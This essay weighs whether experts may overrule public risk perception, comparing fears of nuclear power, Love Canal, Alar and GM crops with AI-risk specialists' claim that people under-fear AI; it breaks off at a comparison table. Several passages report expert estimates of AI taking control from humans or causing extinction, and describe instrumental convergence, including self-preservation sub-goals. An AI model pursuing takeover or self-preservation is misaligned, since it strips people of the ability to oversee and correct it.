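# When experts overrule the public about risk: is it consistent to say people fear nuclear power too much and AI too little?

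## What it means for experts to override the public about a risk

Experts and the public often disagree about how dangerous something is, and governments then have to decide whose judgement to follow. For half a century, some scientists and legal scholars have argued that people fear nuclear power, industrial chemicals and genetically modified (GM) crops more than the evidence warrants, and that policy should not be based on that fear. Many specialists in the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that the public worries too little about AI, and that governments should act before the public demands it.

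More than a hundred Nobel laureates made the older complaint in a June 2016 open letter to Greenpeace, the United Nations and the world's governments (Support Precision Agriculture, *Laureates Letter Supporting Precision Agriculture (GMOs)*, 2016). Their main example was Golden Rice, a variety genetically engineered to supply vitamin A. They wrote that there had never been a confirmed case of harm to health from eating GM crops, while vitamin A deficiency caused one to two million preventable deaths a year. They asked governments to speed farmers' access to GM seeds and to stop opposition "based on emotion and dogma contradicted by data". In response, Greenpeace told Sustainable Brands that Golden Rice was not yet a viable product.

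Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, has made the newer complaint that people fear AI too little. He told CBS News in 2025 that "people haven't understood what's coming", and estimated a 10% to 20% risk that AI will eventually take control from humans.

A person may think that people fear nuclear power too much and AI too little, and so want governments to discount public alarm about nuclear power and public calm about AI. If no single principle supports both demands, they rest on a double standard, because they treat the two cases differently without a relevant difference that one can defend independently of the conclusion one wants.

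### Override and misfearing

An override is policy that follows expert judgement of a risk where that judgement conflicts with what most of the public believes or wants. Over-fear is public concern about a risk that is higher than the best available evidence supports; under-fear is concern that is lower. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has a word for both errors together, misfearing. As Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, explains it, people are sometimes fearful where there is no significant danger and sometimes neglect serious risks, and both errors come from bounded rationality, the ordinary limits on how well people process information. (Dan Kahan and colleagues, whom he was answering, trace people's fears to their cultural commitments instead.)

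On this account, people can fear some dangers too much and others too little for the same reason. They tend to judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example of it. For instance, they buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake and let it lapse as the memory fades, even though the risk is no lower. Anyone who explains exaggerated fears this way should also expect people to neglect some dangers.

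In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared its own experts' ranking of environmental problems with the public's, and found that the public worried more than the experts about some risks and less about others (Sunstein, 2001, *The Laws of Fear*). Radioactive waste and radiation from nuclear accidents were among the public's leading health concerns, but the experts did not rank either one at all. The public put indoor air pollution and indoor radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and can cause lung cancer, at the very bottom of its list, while the experts ranked both high. Surveys of radiation experts show the same pattern for different sources of radiation. *The perception gap* (Slovic, 2012) reports that most of these experts rate nuclear power and nuclear waste as less risky than the public does, and radon and medical X-rays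 as riskier.

Such a gap does not by itself prove that the public misfears anything, because the definitions judge fear against the evidence, and experts can misread evidence. People may also know the facts and weigh them differently. Slovic holds that acceptance of a risk depends partly on trust in those who manage the technology and on whether people see a benefit to themselves, and that differences in knowledge do not explain the gap in any simple way. A dispute between scientists and campaigners also does not always involve overriding the public. The laureates were writing against Greenpeace, and a government that took their advice would be overriding the public only in countries where most people shared Greenpeace's view.

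### Four strengths of override

Governments and experts can override public judgement to different degrees. They can try to persuade the public, insulate an agency from public pressure, act without public demand, or act against a clear public majority. Reasons that justify a mild override may be far too weak to justify a strong one.

Persuasion leaves the public free to disagree, so it is an override only in the weakest sense. It is still defensible only if the message is true and the experts are candid about what they do not know. Philip Abelson, then science advisor to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, thought the EPA's radon warnings failed on both counts. The agency had cited about 16,000 lung cancer deaths a year, with an upper limit of 43,200. In *Radon Today*, Abelson objected that the agency had based these numbers mainly on uranium miners, many of whom had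 breathed high doses in dusty, unventilated mines, and had extrapolated from them to low doses in homes. He accused it of trying to frighten people. Persuasion about AI raises a related difficulty. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that talking directly about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe, may not be a viable way to mobilise people, and that campaigners should reframe the message. That may be good advice on communication, but campaigners who fear extinction could end up winning support by talking about something else.

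After comparing the rankings, the EPA noted with some concern that its policies and budget seemed to follow the public's preoccupations rather than its own experts' priorities. A legislature could reduce the public's influence by letting the agency set priorities from its own ranking and by fixing its budget for several years. The institutional argument for insulating an agency this way is that it will do better over many decisions than it would under public pressure, and that voters can still remove the politicians who gave it this freedom. This argument doesn't require the agency to be right about any one hazard.

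Acting without public demand is different again, because the public has not refused action but merely not asked for it. *EPA's perspective on risks from residential radon exposure* reports that the agency's experts judged radon to be the most serious environmental carcinogen that the general public faced and that the EPA had to address. The EPA ran a radon programme and set goals for radon levels even though the public ranked the gas last. Such action has to be justified by the hazard itself, on the grounds that the harm is real and that reducing it costs little enough that people would probably agree if they looked into it. Abelson's objection is even stronger against this argument than against persuasion, because money and effort now depend on the disputed numbers.

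The strongest kind of override nearly happened in New Jersey. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Placing Risk Between Panic and Apathy* describes a government plan to mix soil containing low-level radioactive waste with ordinary dirt and dump it in an abandoned quarry near the rural town of Vernon. State experts considered the threat insignificant, but residents threatened civil disobedience and blocked the plan. Meanwhile, the state's public was ignoring official warnings about radon. If most residents opposed the plan, as their resistance suggests, a correct estimate of the radiation dose would not have been enough to justify going ahead. Officials would also have needed a reason to impose even a small risk on people who had considered it and said no. Whether going ahead would have overridden the public also depends on which public is counted, since most people in New Jersey might have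 been indifferent to the plan.

### Permitting and restricting

When experts think the public fears an activity too much, overriding the public usually means permitting the activity, and when they think the public fears it too little, overriding usually means restricting it. The laureates want farmers to be free to plant Golden Rice, and New Jersey's officials wanted to use the quarry. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, by contrast, is a research group that expects smarter-than-human AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods. In its essay *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write that the speed of AI has caught "the voting public flat-footed" and call for a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" to avert catastrophe.

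Correcting for public over-fear or under-fear does not always involve permitting or restricting something. An agency that thinks people worry too much about waste dumps may spend less on cleaning them up without permitting anything new, and a radon programme that only informs householders restricts nobody. The definitions of over-fear and under-fear therefore do not include permission or restriction. Whether restricting people requires a better reason than exposing them to a risk is a separate moral question.

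### AI experts and AI-risk specialists

In discussions of AI, "experts" can mean two groups. AI experts are researchers and practitioners in AI generally, most of whom do not specialise in its risks. AI-risk specialists are a small group with distinct views who work on catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Complaints that the public is too calm about AI come mostly from the specialists.

The public appears more worried about AI than AI experts are. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 people who had written for or presented at AI conferences. They found that 51% of the public were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, collected 4,260 responses from AI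 researchers in mid-2024. When asked for the one thing that worried them most, only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control, meaning the problem of keeping AI systems in line with human values. Larger shares named malicious use, misinformation and jobs.

AI experts do not dismiss the possibility of catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A researcher can give that outcome a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud. O'Donovan and colleagues distrust such numbers because asking for a single probability treats researchers as forecasters and hides how uncertain they are and how much they disagree.

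Specialists in AI safety differ from their colleagues on how serious the risk is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people in AI whether they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The gap is wide, but the exact figures mean little because at most ten safety researchers took part, and most of them came from one fellowship programme.

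Field also found that 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. Specialists may have studied arguments that their colleagues have not, or people who are already worried may enter the field and learn these ideas there. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right, but self-selection can have a large effect. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 40% to 60% if AI development went unimpeded, far above the AI researchers' 5%.

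The advice to "follow the experts" is therefore unclear for AI. A government that compared the public's mood with that of AI experts might try to reassure people, while one that listened to the specialists would try to alarm them. The public's view may also be shifting. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that an Anthropic researcher's resignation post, which accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, had drawn over 110 million views in September 2026.

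### Probability, severity and expected harm

To say that people fear something too much or too little, one needs a standard for the right level of fear. The usual standard is expected harm, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a hazard with a 1 in 10 chance each year of killing 100 people has an expected harm of 10 deaths a year, while one with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing 10 million people has an expected harm of 100 deaths a year.

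- First hazard: 0.1 × 100 = 10 expected deaths a year
- Second hazard: 0.00001 × 10,000,000 = 100 expected deaths a year

The rare hazard is ten thousand times less likely than the common one, but its expected harm is ten times greater. People who consider only probability will fear it too little, while those who consider only severity will greatly overestimate it, judging it a hundred thousand times worse. But if its true probability is 1 in 10 million, its expected harm is only one death a year and the ranking reverses. Any record of past accidents is probably too short to distinguish this probability from the one first assumed.

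Most people do not reason this way about frightening risks. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, report that people would pay the same amount to remove a vividly described cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water even when the risk was ten times as high. People also wanted the same payment to accept a painful but harmless electric shock whether the chance of the shock was 1% or 100%.

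Specialists' warnings about AI are hard to put into this form because they describe different events over different periods. CBS News reports Hinton's 10% to 20% as the chance that AI takes control from humans, while Axios reports it as the chance of human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, put extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) describes a November 2026 lecture in which Paul Christiano, a prominent AI-safety researcher, said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die in the transition. A takeover that most people survive and an extinction differ in severity, so anyone comparing expert and public concern first has to settle which event both are judging.

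### Direction-neutral principles

A direction-neutral principle is a rule for when experts may override the public that applies the same way whether the public fears a risk too much or too little. Such a rule may depend on the evidence, the stakes, the reliability of the experts, the drawbacks of acting and the consent of those affected. Neither "experts may calm the public but never alarm it" nor "always side with whoever is more afraid" is direction-neutral.

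Suppose a rule allows an override only when experts with a good record on similar questions largely agree and the expected benefit is well above the downsides. Under this rule, an override might be justified to approve Golden Rice but not to ban advanced AI, because AI experts and AI-risk specialists disagree. With different facts, the verdicts might be reversed. Either pair of verdicts would be consistent, because the rule doesn't depend on whether the public overestimates or underestimates the risk.

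Someone can word a rule neutrally and still pick its factors to produce the verdict they wanted. One check is to apply the rule to a case that nobody had in mind when choosing it, such as radon, a danger that the public neglects and that has nothing to do with AI. Someone who supports both the EPA's radon programme and the planting of Golden Rice already accepts overriding the public both when it worries too little and when it worries too much. If that person objects to an override on AI, the objection must rest on something other than its direction, such as the quality of the evidence or the cost of the restrictions.

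## The argument for overruling public fear of nuclear power, chemicals and GM crops

Sunstein divides people who argue about risk policy into technocrats and populists. Technocrats think the public is often ill-informed, so regulators should follow the evidence and try to educate people who have the facts wrong. Populists distrust experts and think a democratic government should respond to what its citizens fear. Sunstein mostly sides with the technocrats. His basic conclusion in *The Laws of Fear*, a review of a book of Slovic's papers, is that sensible law "will follow statistical evidence, not ordinary people".

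The technocratic argument is the argument that risk policy should rest on expert estimates of harm and cost, not on public alarm or public calm. It has four premises:

- The public and experts rank risks differently, and the experts' ranking is closer to the truth.
- Known errors of judgement explain the public's ranking.
- When policy follows the public's ranking, people die whom the government could have saved with the same money.
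- Experts would set better priorities if public pressure could not easily reach them.

Supporters have mostly used this argument against fear of nuclear power, chemicals and GM crops, but it would apply just as well to a danger that people ignore. All four premises are factual claims, and critics have disputed each of them.

### How the public and experts rank hazards

In 1976 researchers compared how four groups rated the risk of 30 activities and technologies, including handguns, food colouring and nuclear power. Three groups were lay people (members of the League of Women Voters, students, and members of the Active Club), and the fourth was made up of experts. According to *Rating the Risks*, participants put the items in order, gave the least risky one a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item scored 200 was judged twenty times as risky as the lowest. Slovic later presented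 the ranking in *Perception of risk* (1987), and it became the standard example of the gap between experts and the public.

The League members and the students ranked nuclear power the riskiest of all 30 items, and the Active Club ranked it eighth. The experts thought it much less risky than the lay groups did, and were more worried about X-rays, surgery and swimming. The researchers then compared the ratings with the best available estimates of annual deaths, which existed for 25 of the items. The experts' ratings correlated with the death estimates at 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The three lay groups' correlations were between 0.50 and 0.62.

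These numbers do not quite show that the experts were better at the task. The researchers concluded that the experts took "risk" to mean annual deaths, while lay people seemed to count other things too, such as dread and the potential for disaster. The groups may have been answering different questions, and whether the public's question is reasonable depends partly on values.

But lay people and experts also had very different beliefs about how many people a nuclear accident could kill. Almost 40% of lay respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were disastrous, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, a US government analysis published in 1975, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, and that the odds against it were about 2,000,000 to 1 in any year with 100 reactors running.

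The official estimate was less reliable than it looked. It counted only prompt deaths and left out people who would die of cancer years later. In a 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, Guerra and Khlaaf note that the study also overlooked some causes of accidents, such as earthquakes and ageing equipment, and that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) moved away from it in 1979. Then, in March of that year, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, a type of accident the study had listed among the most probable. The experts had understood how an accident was likely to start, but that doesn't show whether they were right about how many people the worst one would kill.

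Some psychologists doubt that there is a general gap between experts and the public. In *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, Rowe and Wright (2001) reviewed the nine studies that had compared the two groups and found little evidence that experts judge risks differently or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and the later ones did not separate expertise from social and demographic differences. For instance, if the experts in a sample are mostly men, and men tend to rate risks lower, the gap may be due to sex rather than expertise.

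Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) report in *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay* that only one earlier study had tested accuracy directly, and that it used 15 experts from a mixture of fields. They ran a new test with insurance underwriters and university students, and found that both groups were quite good at ranking lethal events by likelihood.

This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that experts are better at judging risk in general. It is less of a problem for a technocrat who relies on specialists in each hazard. An underwriter's sense of how people die is little help in judging the health effects of radon, which radiation scientists have studied for decades. But even specialists may disagree. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic (1992), in *Intuitive toxicology*, found that toxicologists' views on chemicals differed greatly from lay people's, and also differed among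 toxicologists in industry, universities and government. The toxicologists were sharply divided on whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effect on human health. A government that wants to follow the experts on a chemical may therefore have to choose among them.

The evidence on rankings is also old. A survey from 1976, or even from 2012, can't show whether most people object to nuclear power today. People who rate a technology as risky may also still want it. A government that licenses new reactors with majority support is not overriding the public, even if a large minority is still afraid.

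### Why people misjudge risks

The main explanation for the public's errors is that people judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. In one study that Sunstein discusses, Slovic told people that about 50,000 Americans died in motor vehicle accidents each year and asked them to estimate the deaths from forty other causes. They guessed too high for tornadoes, botulism, cancer and homicide, and too low for stroke, asthma, emphysema and diabetes. The causes they overestimated were dramatic and got a lot of publicity. Those they underestimated tended to kill one person at a time, and many people live with them for years.

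The League members' and students' estimates of deaths from smoking were far too low. *Lesson 2 Background Notes*, a set of teaching materials, gives figures from the 1976 research. The technical estimate was 150,000 deaths a year in the United States. The League members' average guess was 6,900, too low by a factor of about 22, and the students' was 2,400, too low by a factor of about 62. These were the two groups that rated nuclear power the greatest risk on the list.

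Strong emotion can make people ignore probability altogether, as in the experiments on arsenic and electric shocks. In extreme cases, they worry about the worst outcome however unlikely it is. Sunstein (2002) points out in *Probability Neglect* that the same tendency can also lead people to treat a risk as nonexistent even when the chance of harm over a lifetime is far from trivial.

Friedman (2014) disputes the idea that mistakes like these explain what the public wants from government. He asked 3,000 Americans to compare 100 life-threatening risks in pairs, and their perceptions of how many people each risk killed correlated with the true numbers at 0.82. But these perceptions explained relatively little of what respondents wanted the government to do. Their priorities mostly reflected judgements about which victims deserved more protection and where it was appropriate for government to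 step in. If Friedman is right, correcting people's factual errors might not change their demands much.

Friedman's result is compatible with the huge error on smoking. A correlation measures whether people's estimates rise and fall with the true numbers, not whether the estimates are the right size. Someone who divided every true death toll by 20 would still have a correlation of 1. People seem fairly good at ranking risks but bad at judging how much bigger one is than another. Technocrats have good evidence that the public gets the size of risks wrong, but less evidence that this is why people want strict rules for some hazards and not others.

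### How alarm spreads

Individual errors also don't explain why millions of people become frightened of the same thing at the same time. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, argue that people catch such fears from one another. They call the process an availability cascade. It usually begins with a striking event. Some people express alarm, and others who know little about the danger take that alarm as evidence that it is real. Still others have doubts but keep quiet, because they don't want to seem callous. As a result people hear more and more about the danger and less and less from sceptics, which makes examples of it even easier to recall. Activists, companies and officials who understand the process can try to start a cascade deliberately. (Kuran and Sunstein's article also appears, in shortened form, in Sunstein's 2002 book *Risk and Reason*.)

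Their main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway near Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company filled it with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste, covered the waste with dirt and sold the site to the local school board for $1. A school, a playground and more than 200 houses were later built. In 1976, after several years of heavy rain, the canal overflowed. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements. The EPA confirmed the finding in early 1978 but reported that the levels were not threatening.

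The residents were not reassured. Lois Gibbs, who lived nearby, went door to door to organise protests and later appeared on national television. New York's health commissioner declared an emergency, and the governor, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families. Studies then reported high rates of miscarriage and disease, and chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. Later reviewers discredited these studies, but the press had already covered them widely. In May 1980 President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up hazardous waste sites, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion to the programme.

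Kuran and Sunstein write that no one has proved that Love Canal ever posed a significant risk to anyone. The state health department's follow-up studies found no abnormal health trends among residents. In 1982 the EPA analysed 6,000 samples of soil, air and groundwater and reported no evidence of environmental contamination.

This evidence is weaker than it may seem. The government had moved the residents away from Love Canal, so their later health can't show what would have happened if they had stayed. A study of them could rule out a large epidemic, but there were too few of them for it to detect a modest effect on a rare disease. Suppose the 939 families included about 3,000 people, and a certain cancer normally affects 1 person in 10,000 each year. The expected number of cases in ten years would be three, or six if the waste had doubled the risk. But six or more cases would occur by chance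 about one time in twelve even if the waste had no effect.

It would also be unfair to judge officials' decisions in 1978 by tests done in 1982. They knew that a company had buried thousands of tons of chemicals beneath a school playground and that carcinogens had turned up in basements. Moving the nearest families may have been reasonable on that evidence. Spending billions of dollars on waste sites across the country is harder to defend, although the EPA had been working on a law about abandoned waste before Love Canal became national news.

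The scare over Alar depended more directly on disputed science. Growers sprayed this chemical on apples to keep them on the tree longer. About 1% of it is UDMH, which caused tumours in rodents at high doses. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, calculated from early test results that about 1 in 4,200 exposed preschool children would develop cancer, or between 4,700 and 6,200 children in all. The television programme *60 Minutes* presented the claim in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones. Demand for apples collapsed, and growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months. The manufacturer took Alar off the US market that year.

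The EPA estimated the risk at 1 in 111,000 and later lowered this to 1 in 250,000, about a sixtieth of the environmental group's figure. A United Nations panel concluded that Alar was not dangerous to people at all. But Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge in a footnote that David Rall and Philip Landrigan have defended the case against Alar as solid science. All of the estimates depend on extrapolating from rodents to children, which toxicologists disagree about. Even the EPA's lower figure, applied to the same number of children, comes to about 80 to 100 cancers, for a chemical that mainly helped growers keep apples on trees and make them look better. A regulator might reasonably have withdrawn Alar without any panic. Kuran and Sunstein's better complaint is that the panic was an expensive way to do it, and that children may have eaten fewer apples as a result.

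European opposition to GM crops is another example. In 1998 consumers across Europe were rejecting GM food, and vandals attacked British test sites so often that the government tried to hide their locations. Americans were fairly relaxed about the same crops, perhaps because most did not know how common they were. The contrast suggests that public concern depended on something besides the crops, but it doesn't show which public was right. Some of the opposition was not about safety, so feeding trials could not answer it. Prince Charles, for example, objected that genetic modification takes mankind into realms that belong to God.

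Kuran and Sunstein say that cascades can also do good, by drawing attention to serious problems that people have ignored. In the 1970s few Americans thought that second-hand smoke was harmful, and anyone who complained about it risked an angry reply. By 1999 most thought it was harmful. So we still need independent evidence about a hazard to judge whether a fear that spread through a cascade is exaggerated.

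### What misplaced fear costs

A mistaken fear can cause deaths by using up money that would have saved more people elsewhere, or by making people switch from the feared activity to a more dangerous one.

Kuran and Sunstein cite an estimate that the US government could save another 60,000 lives a year at no extra cost, or save as many as it does now and spend $31 billion less. The estimate comes from an unpublished 1994 Harvard doctoral dissertation by Tammy Tengs, which they cite by way of a report from a Harvard group on risk regulation. The 60,000 figure measures the total gain from moving money to better uses, and public fear is only one reason the money is misdirected. Sunstein says that interest groups play a large role, and old laws and badly coordinated agencies probably do too. The figure is best read as an upper limit on the lives lost because misplaced fear misdirects this spending,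 since it doesn't show how much of the waste comes from fear.

The argument also assumes that the money saved would go where it does the most good. Kuran and Sunstein suggest that tax incentives and information campaigns on diet and exercise could have saved tens of thousands of lives a year for much less than the cost of Superfund. But a legislature that cut Superfund might have spent the savings on something else or lowered taxes.

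Kuran and Sunstein's example of people switching to a more dangerous activity is the response to the crash of TWA flight 800, which killed all 230 people on board in 1996. None of the evidence pointed to a bomb or a missile, but rumours of terrorism led to new airport security measures estimated to cost more than $6 billion in total. They argued that by making flying slower and more expensive, the measures would lead some people to drive instead, which is far more dangerous. This is a good argument about ordinary accident risk. But it relied on aviation's past safety record, and two years after they made it, hijackers killed almost 3,000 people in the attacks of 11 September 2001. The attacks show that a good safety record can be a poor guide to a rare disaster that someone is planning, although they don't prove that the 1996 measures, which failed to prevent them, were worthwhile.

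Supporters of nuclear power make a similar argument about energy. Lindberg, in *Recalibrating nuclear risk*, writes for the World Nuclear Association, an industry body. He argues that fear of radiation has slowed the spread of nuclear power, that countries have burned fossil fuels instead, and that the resulting air pollution has caused many millions of premature deaths. He does not show how he arrives at this number. A proper estimate would have roughly this form:

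- Extra deaths = E × (F − N)

Here E is the amount of electricity that nuclear plants would have produced if people had been less afraid, F is the number of deaths per unit of electricity from whatever replaced it, and N is the number of deaths per unit from nuclear power. Coal smoke kills people even when there is no accident, so F can be large. N depends partly on estimates of rare accidents, like those in the Reactor Safety Study. E is probably the hardest to know, because fear doesn't explain every plant that was never built. Reactors are also expensive and slow to build, and Guerra and Khlaaf put the usual development time at ten to twenty years. The estimate is easier when a country closes working reactors for political reasons, because we know roughly how much electricity it gave up and what it burned instead.

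The one to two million preventable deaths a year that the laureates cite in their case for Golden Rice are the total from vitamin A deficiency, not the number caused by opposition to GM crops. To estimate that number, one would have to know how many of those people Golden Rice would have saved and how long its opponents delayed it. Greenpeace's reply that the rice was not yet a viable product bears on these questions. Even so, the number might be very large. If the rice would have prevented only 1% of the deaths, each year of delay would have led to 10,000 to 20,000 deaths.

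### Putting experts beyond the reach of alarm

In his 1993 book *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, Stephen Breyer, who later became a Supreme Court justice, proposed that the government deal with these errors by creating a small group of well-trained risk managers from several disciplines, with the authority to move resources from small problems to large ones. Unlike an ordinary agency, which handles only its own hazards, the group would be able to compare a waste dump with indoor air pollution, for example, and spend the money where it would do more good.

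Kuran and Sunstein support a group like Breyer's and add several weaker measures. They suggest a website where anyone could look up the best estimate of a risk and read both sides where scientists disagree. Outside scientists would review the evidence before an agency acted on it. A new committee in Congress would rank risks and have a say over spending, and courts would strike down rules that plainly do more harm than good. Unlike the website, which would only inform people, the committee and Breyer's group would make it harder for a sudden public demand to become policy.

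The United States already has an office that could do part of this work, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA). *An Expanded Version of OIRA Can Ensure Democratic Accountability* (2023) describes it as part of the White House budget office, with about 45 full-time staff, including economists, lawyers and policy analysts. President Reagan ordered it in 1981 to review major rules that agencies propose. Kuran and Sunstein wanted to give it authority over priorities as well, so that it could keep huge resources from going to small risks and make sure that large risks got attention.

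At Breyer's confirmation hearing in 1994, Senator Joe Biden attacked the thinking behind the proposal. He said Americans knew perfectly well that coal dust killed more people than nuclear reactors did, but feared reactors more anyway. He called it "incredibly presumptuous and elitist" to assume that they would change their values if they saw a cost-benefit analysis. Kuran and Sunstein partly agree. They think experts should protect policy from misinformation. But they also think policy may have to depart from expert rankings when people have considered the facts and still find some risks less acceptable than others, and they describe this as their main difference from Breyer.

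Experts can also make mistakes that nobody outside the group will correct. Kuran and Sunstein admit that scientists have biases and agendas, and that experts with scientific models tend to be more overconfident than lay people when events are hard to predict. They suggest keeping reviewers anonymous so that reviewers feel free to question a popular fear, but anonymity would not reduce their overconfidence.

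Another problem with putting these powers in the White House is that OIRA's head is a political appointee, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The office may be able to resist a public panic, but it is badly placed to resist the president. In February 2025 the White House gave its budget office oversight of rules from agencies that had been independent, including the NRC. Guerra and Khlaaf think this took away the protection from political and industry influence that the NRC had had since the 1970s. Central review can let politicians overrule an agency's scientists, although reformers had hoped it would protect science from politics.

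### The dispute over radiation limits

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider how it regulates radiation. One reason for the deadline was AI's demand for electricity. According to Guerra and Khlaaf, AI companies wanted between 5 and 50 gigawatts of additional power by 2028, while a large reactor produces about one gigawatt.

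The order criticised the linear no-threshold model, which regulators use to estimate the harm from low doses of radiation. The model assumes that the risk of cancer rises in direct proportion to the dose and that no dose is entirely safe. It follows that a small dose to many people does as much harm in total as a large dose to a few. Doses are measured in millisieverts (mSv):

- 10,000 people × 100 mSv each = 1,000,000 person-mSv
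- 1,000,000 people × 1 mSv each = 1,000,000 person-mSv

Under the linear model, both groups would have the same number of extra cancers. If there is a threshold between 1 and 100 mSv, the second group would have none. The difference matters a great deal for nuclear power because a plant in normal operation, or a distant accident, may expose many people to very little radiation. Regulators also rely on the linear model when they require operators to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", a principle that takes cost and feasibility into account.

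Lindberg thinks this approach produces excessive rules and encourages fear because it treats even tiny doses as dangerous. He wants regulators to declare some doses too low to matter, and to compare the risks of a reactor with the risks of not building it. The NRC tried something similar in the 1980s and early 1990s with a policy that classed some radioactive materials as "below regulatory concern". The public was outraged, and the agency withdrew the policy.

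Guerra and Khlaaf reply that the main international bodies on radiation have repeatedly reviewed the evidence and kept the linear model. Critics of the model say that evidence of harm below about 100 mSv is weak or inconclusive, but Guerra and Khlaaf accuse them of cherry-picking studies. They write that cancer risk at low doses is hard to estimate, and that some studies find a higher risk than the linear model predicts. They add that the rival threshold models lack good data on people exposed to low doses, and that the White House offered no scientifically supported alternative when it called the linear model unscientific.

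Experts in radiation mostly support the stricter rule. This matters if governments should follow experts and not the public, because a president who discards the rule is overruling the scientists whose job is to estimate the danger, as well as a public that exaggerates it. The linear model is closer to the popular belief that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe than many critics of public fear would expect. But the radiation bodies were asked only about radiation, and have not ruled on whether a country is safer with more reactors and less coal, the comparison Lindberg wants regulators to make. Guerra and Khlaaf don't settle that question either, because they object to reactors that would power AI, whose benefits they doubt. Their case would be weaker against a reactor that replaced a coal plant.

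### Neglected risks

The people who developed the technocratic argument meant it to apply to neglected risks as well as exaggerated fears. In the EPA's comparison of public and expert rankings, from its 1987 project *Unfinished Business*, the public put hazardous waste sites first, ahead of pesticides, acid rain and radioactive waste. The agency's experts ranked the sites lower. If the agency had followed its experts, it would have moved money from waste sites to radon and indoor air pollution, despite the public's alarm about waste and lack of interest in radon.

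Kuran and Sunstein make the same point about smoking and diet. When they wrote, tobacco was killing about 400,000 Americans a year, and poor diet and lack of exercise another 300,000. Yet during the years of alarm over Love Canal, the government did little about smoking beyond public health warnings, and it subsidised tobacco farmers. Kuran and Sunstein argue for shielding regulators from public pressure partly so that regulators can deal with serious risks that the public ignores.

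Radon also tests whether technocrats apply the same standard of evidence to risks they think the public overestimates and risks they think it underestimates. Critics of the linear model object to radiation limits for nuclear plants for much the same reason that Abelson objected to the EPA's radon figures, which extrapolated from miners' high doses. Someone who rejects extrapolation to low doses for reactors but accepts it for radon in basements needs to explain the difference. There may be a good explanation, since inhaled radon exposes the lungs in a particular way and scientists can study its effects in homes as well as in mines. Without one, a technocrat who wants looser rules for reactors should also be less confident about the radon warnings.

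## The argument that the public fears AI too little

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was complaining about public calm well before most people had heard of the danger. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) explained people's neglect of the risk of human extinction with much of the psychology that technocrats had used against fear of nuclear power and chemicals. When people asked him why more wasn't being done about such a risk if it was real, he replied with a list of errors. People have never lived through an extinction, so they can't remember one. They are overconfident, and they underestimate how often the future surprises them. They have seen films in which someone saves the world. Some may also be "darting their eyes around to see if anyone else is reacting".

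By 2025, when Hinton and Yudkowsky's institute were making it, the complaint had become more political. One reason this matters for policy, according to *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, is that politicians in democracies respond to public demand, and how much they do about an issue depends on its salience, meaning how high people rank it among important problems. A post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI-risk specialists write, is more hopeful. According to *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, awareness of existential risk from AI is "robustly rising", but "we're not there yet", because majority support for regulation aimed specifically at extinction risk is still unlikely.

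### The shared form of the two arguments

The specialists' argument has the same four premises as the technocratic argument, with calm in place of alarm.

| Premise | Nuclear power, chemicals and GM crops | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is right | Experts rate these hazards lower than the public does, and are closer to the truth | AI-risk specialists rate the danger of catastrophe higher than the public does, and are closer to the truth |
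| Why the public is wrong | Vivid examples make people overestimate a danger | A lack of examples makes people underestimate it |
| What the error costs | The government spends money on small risks that could have saved lives elsewhere | Companies build dangerous systems before the government has rules for them |
| What to do | Protect regulators from public alarm | Regulate without waiting for public alarm |

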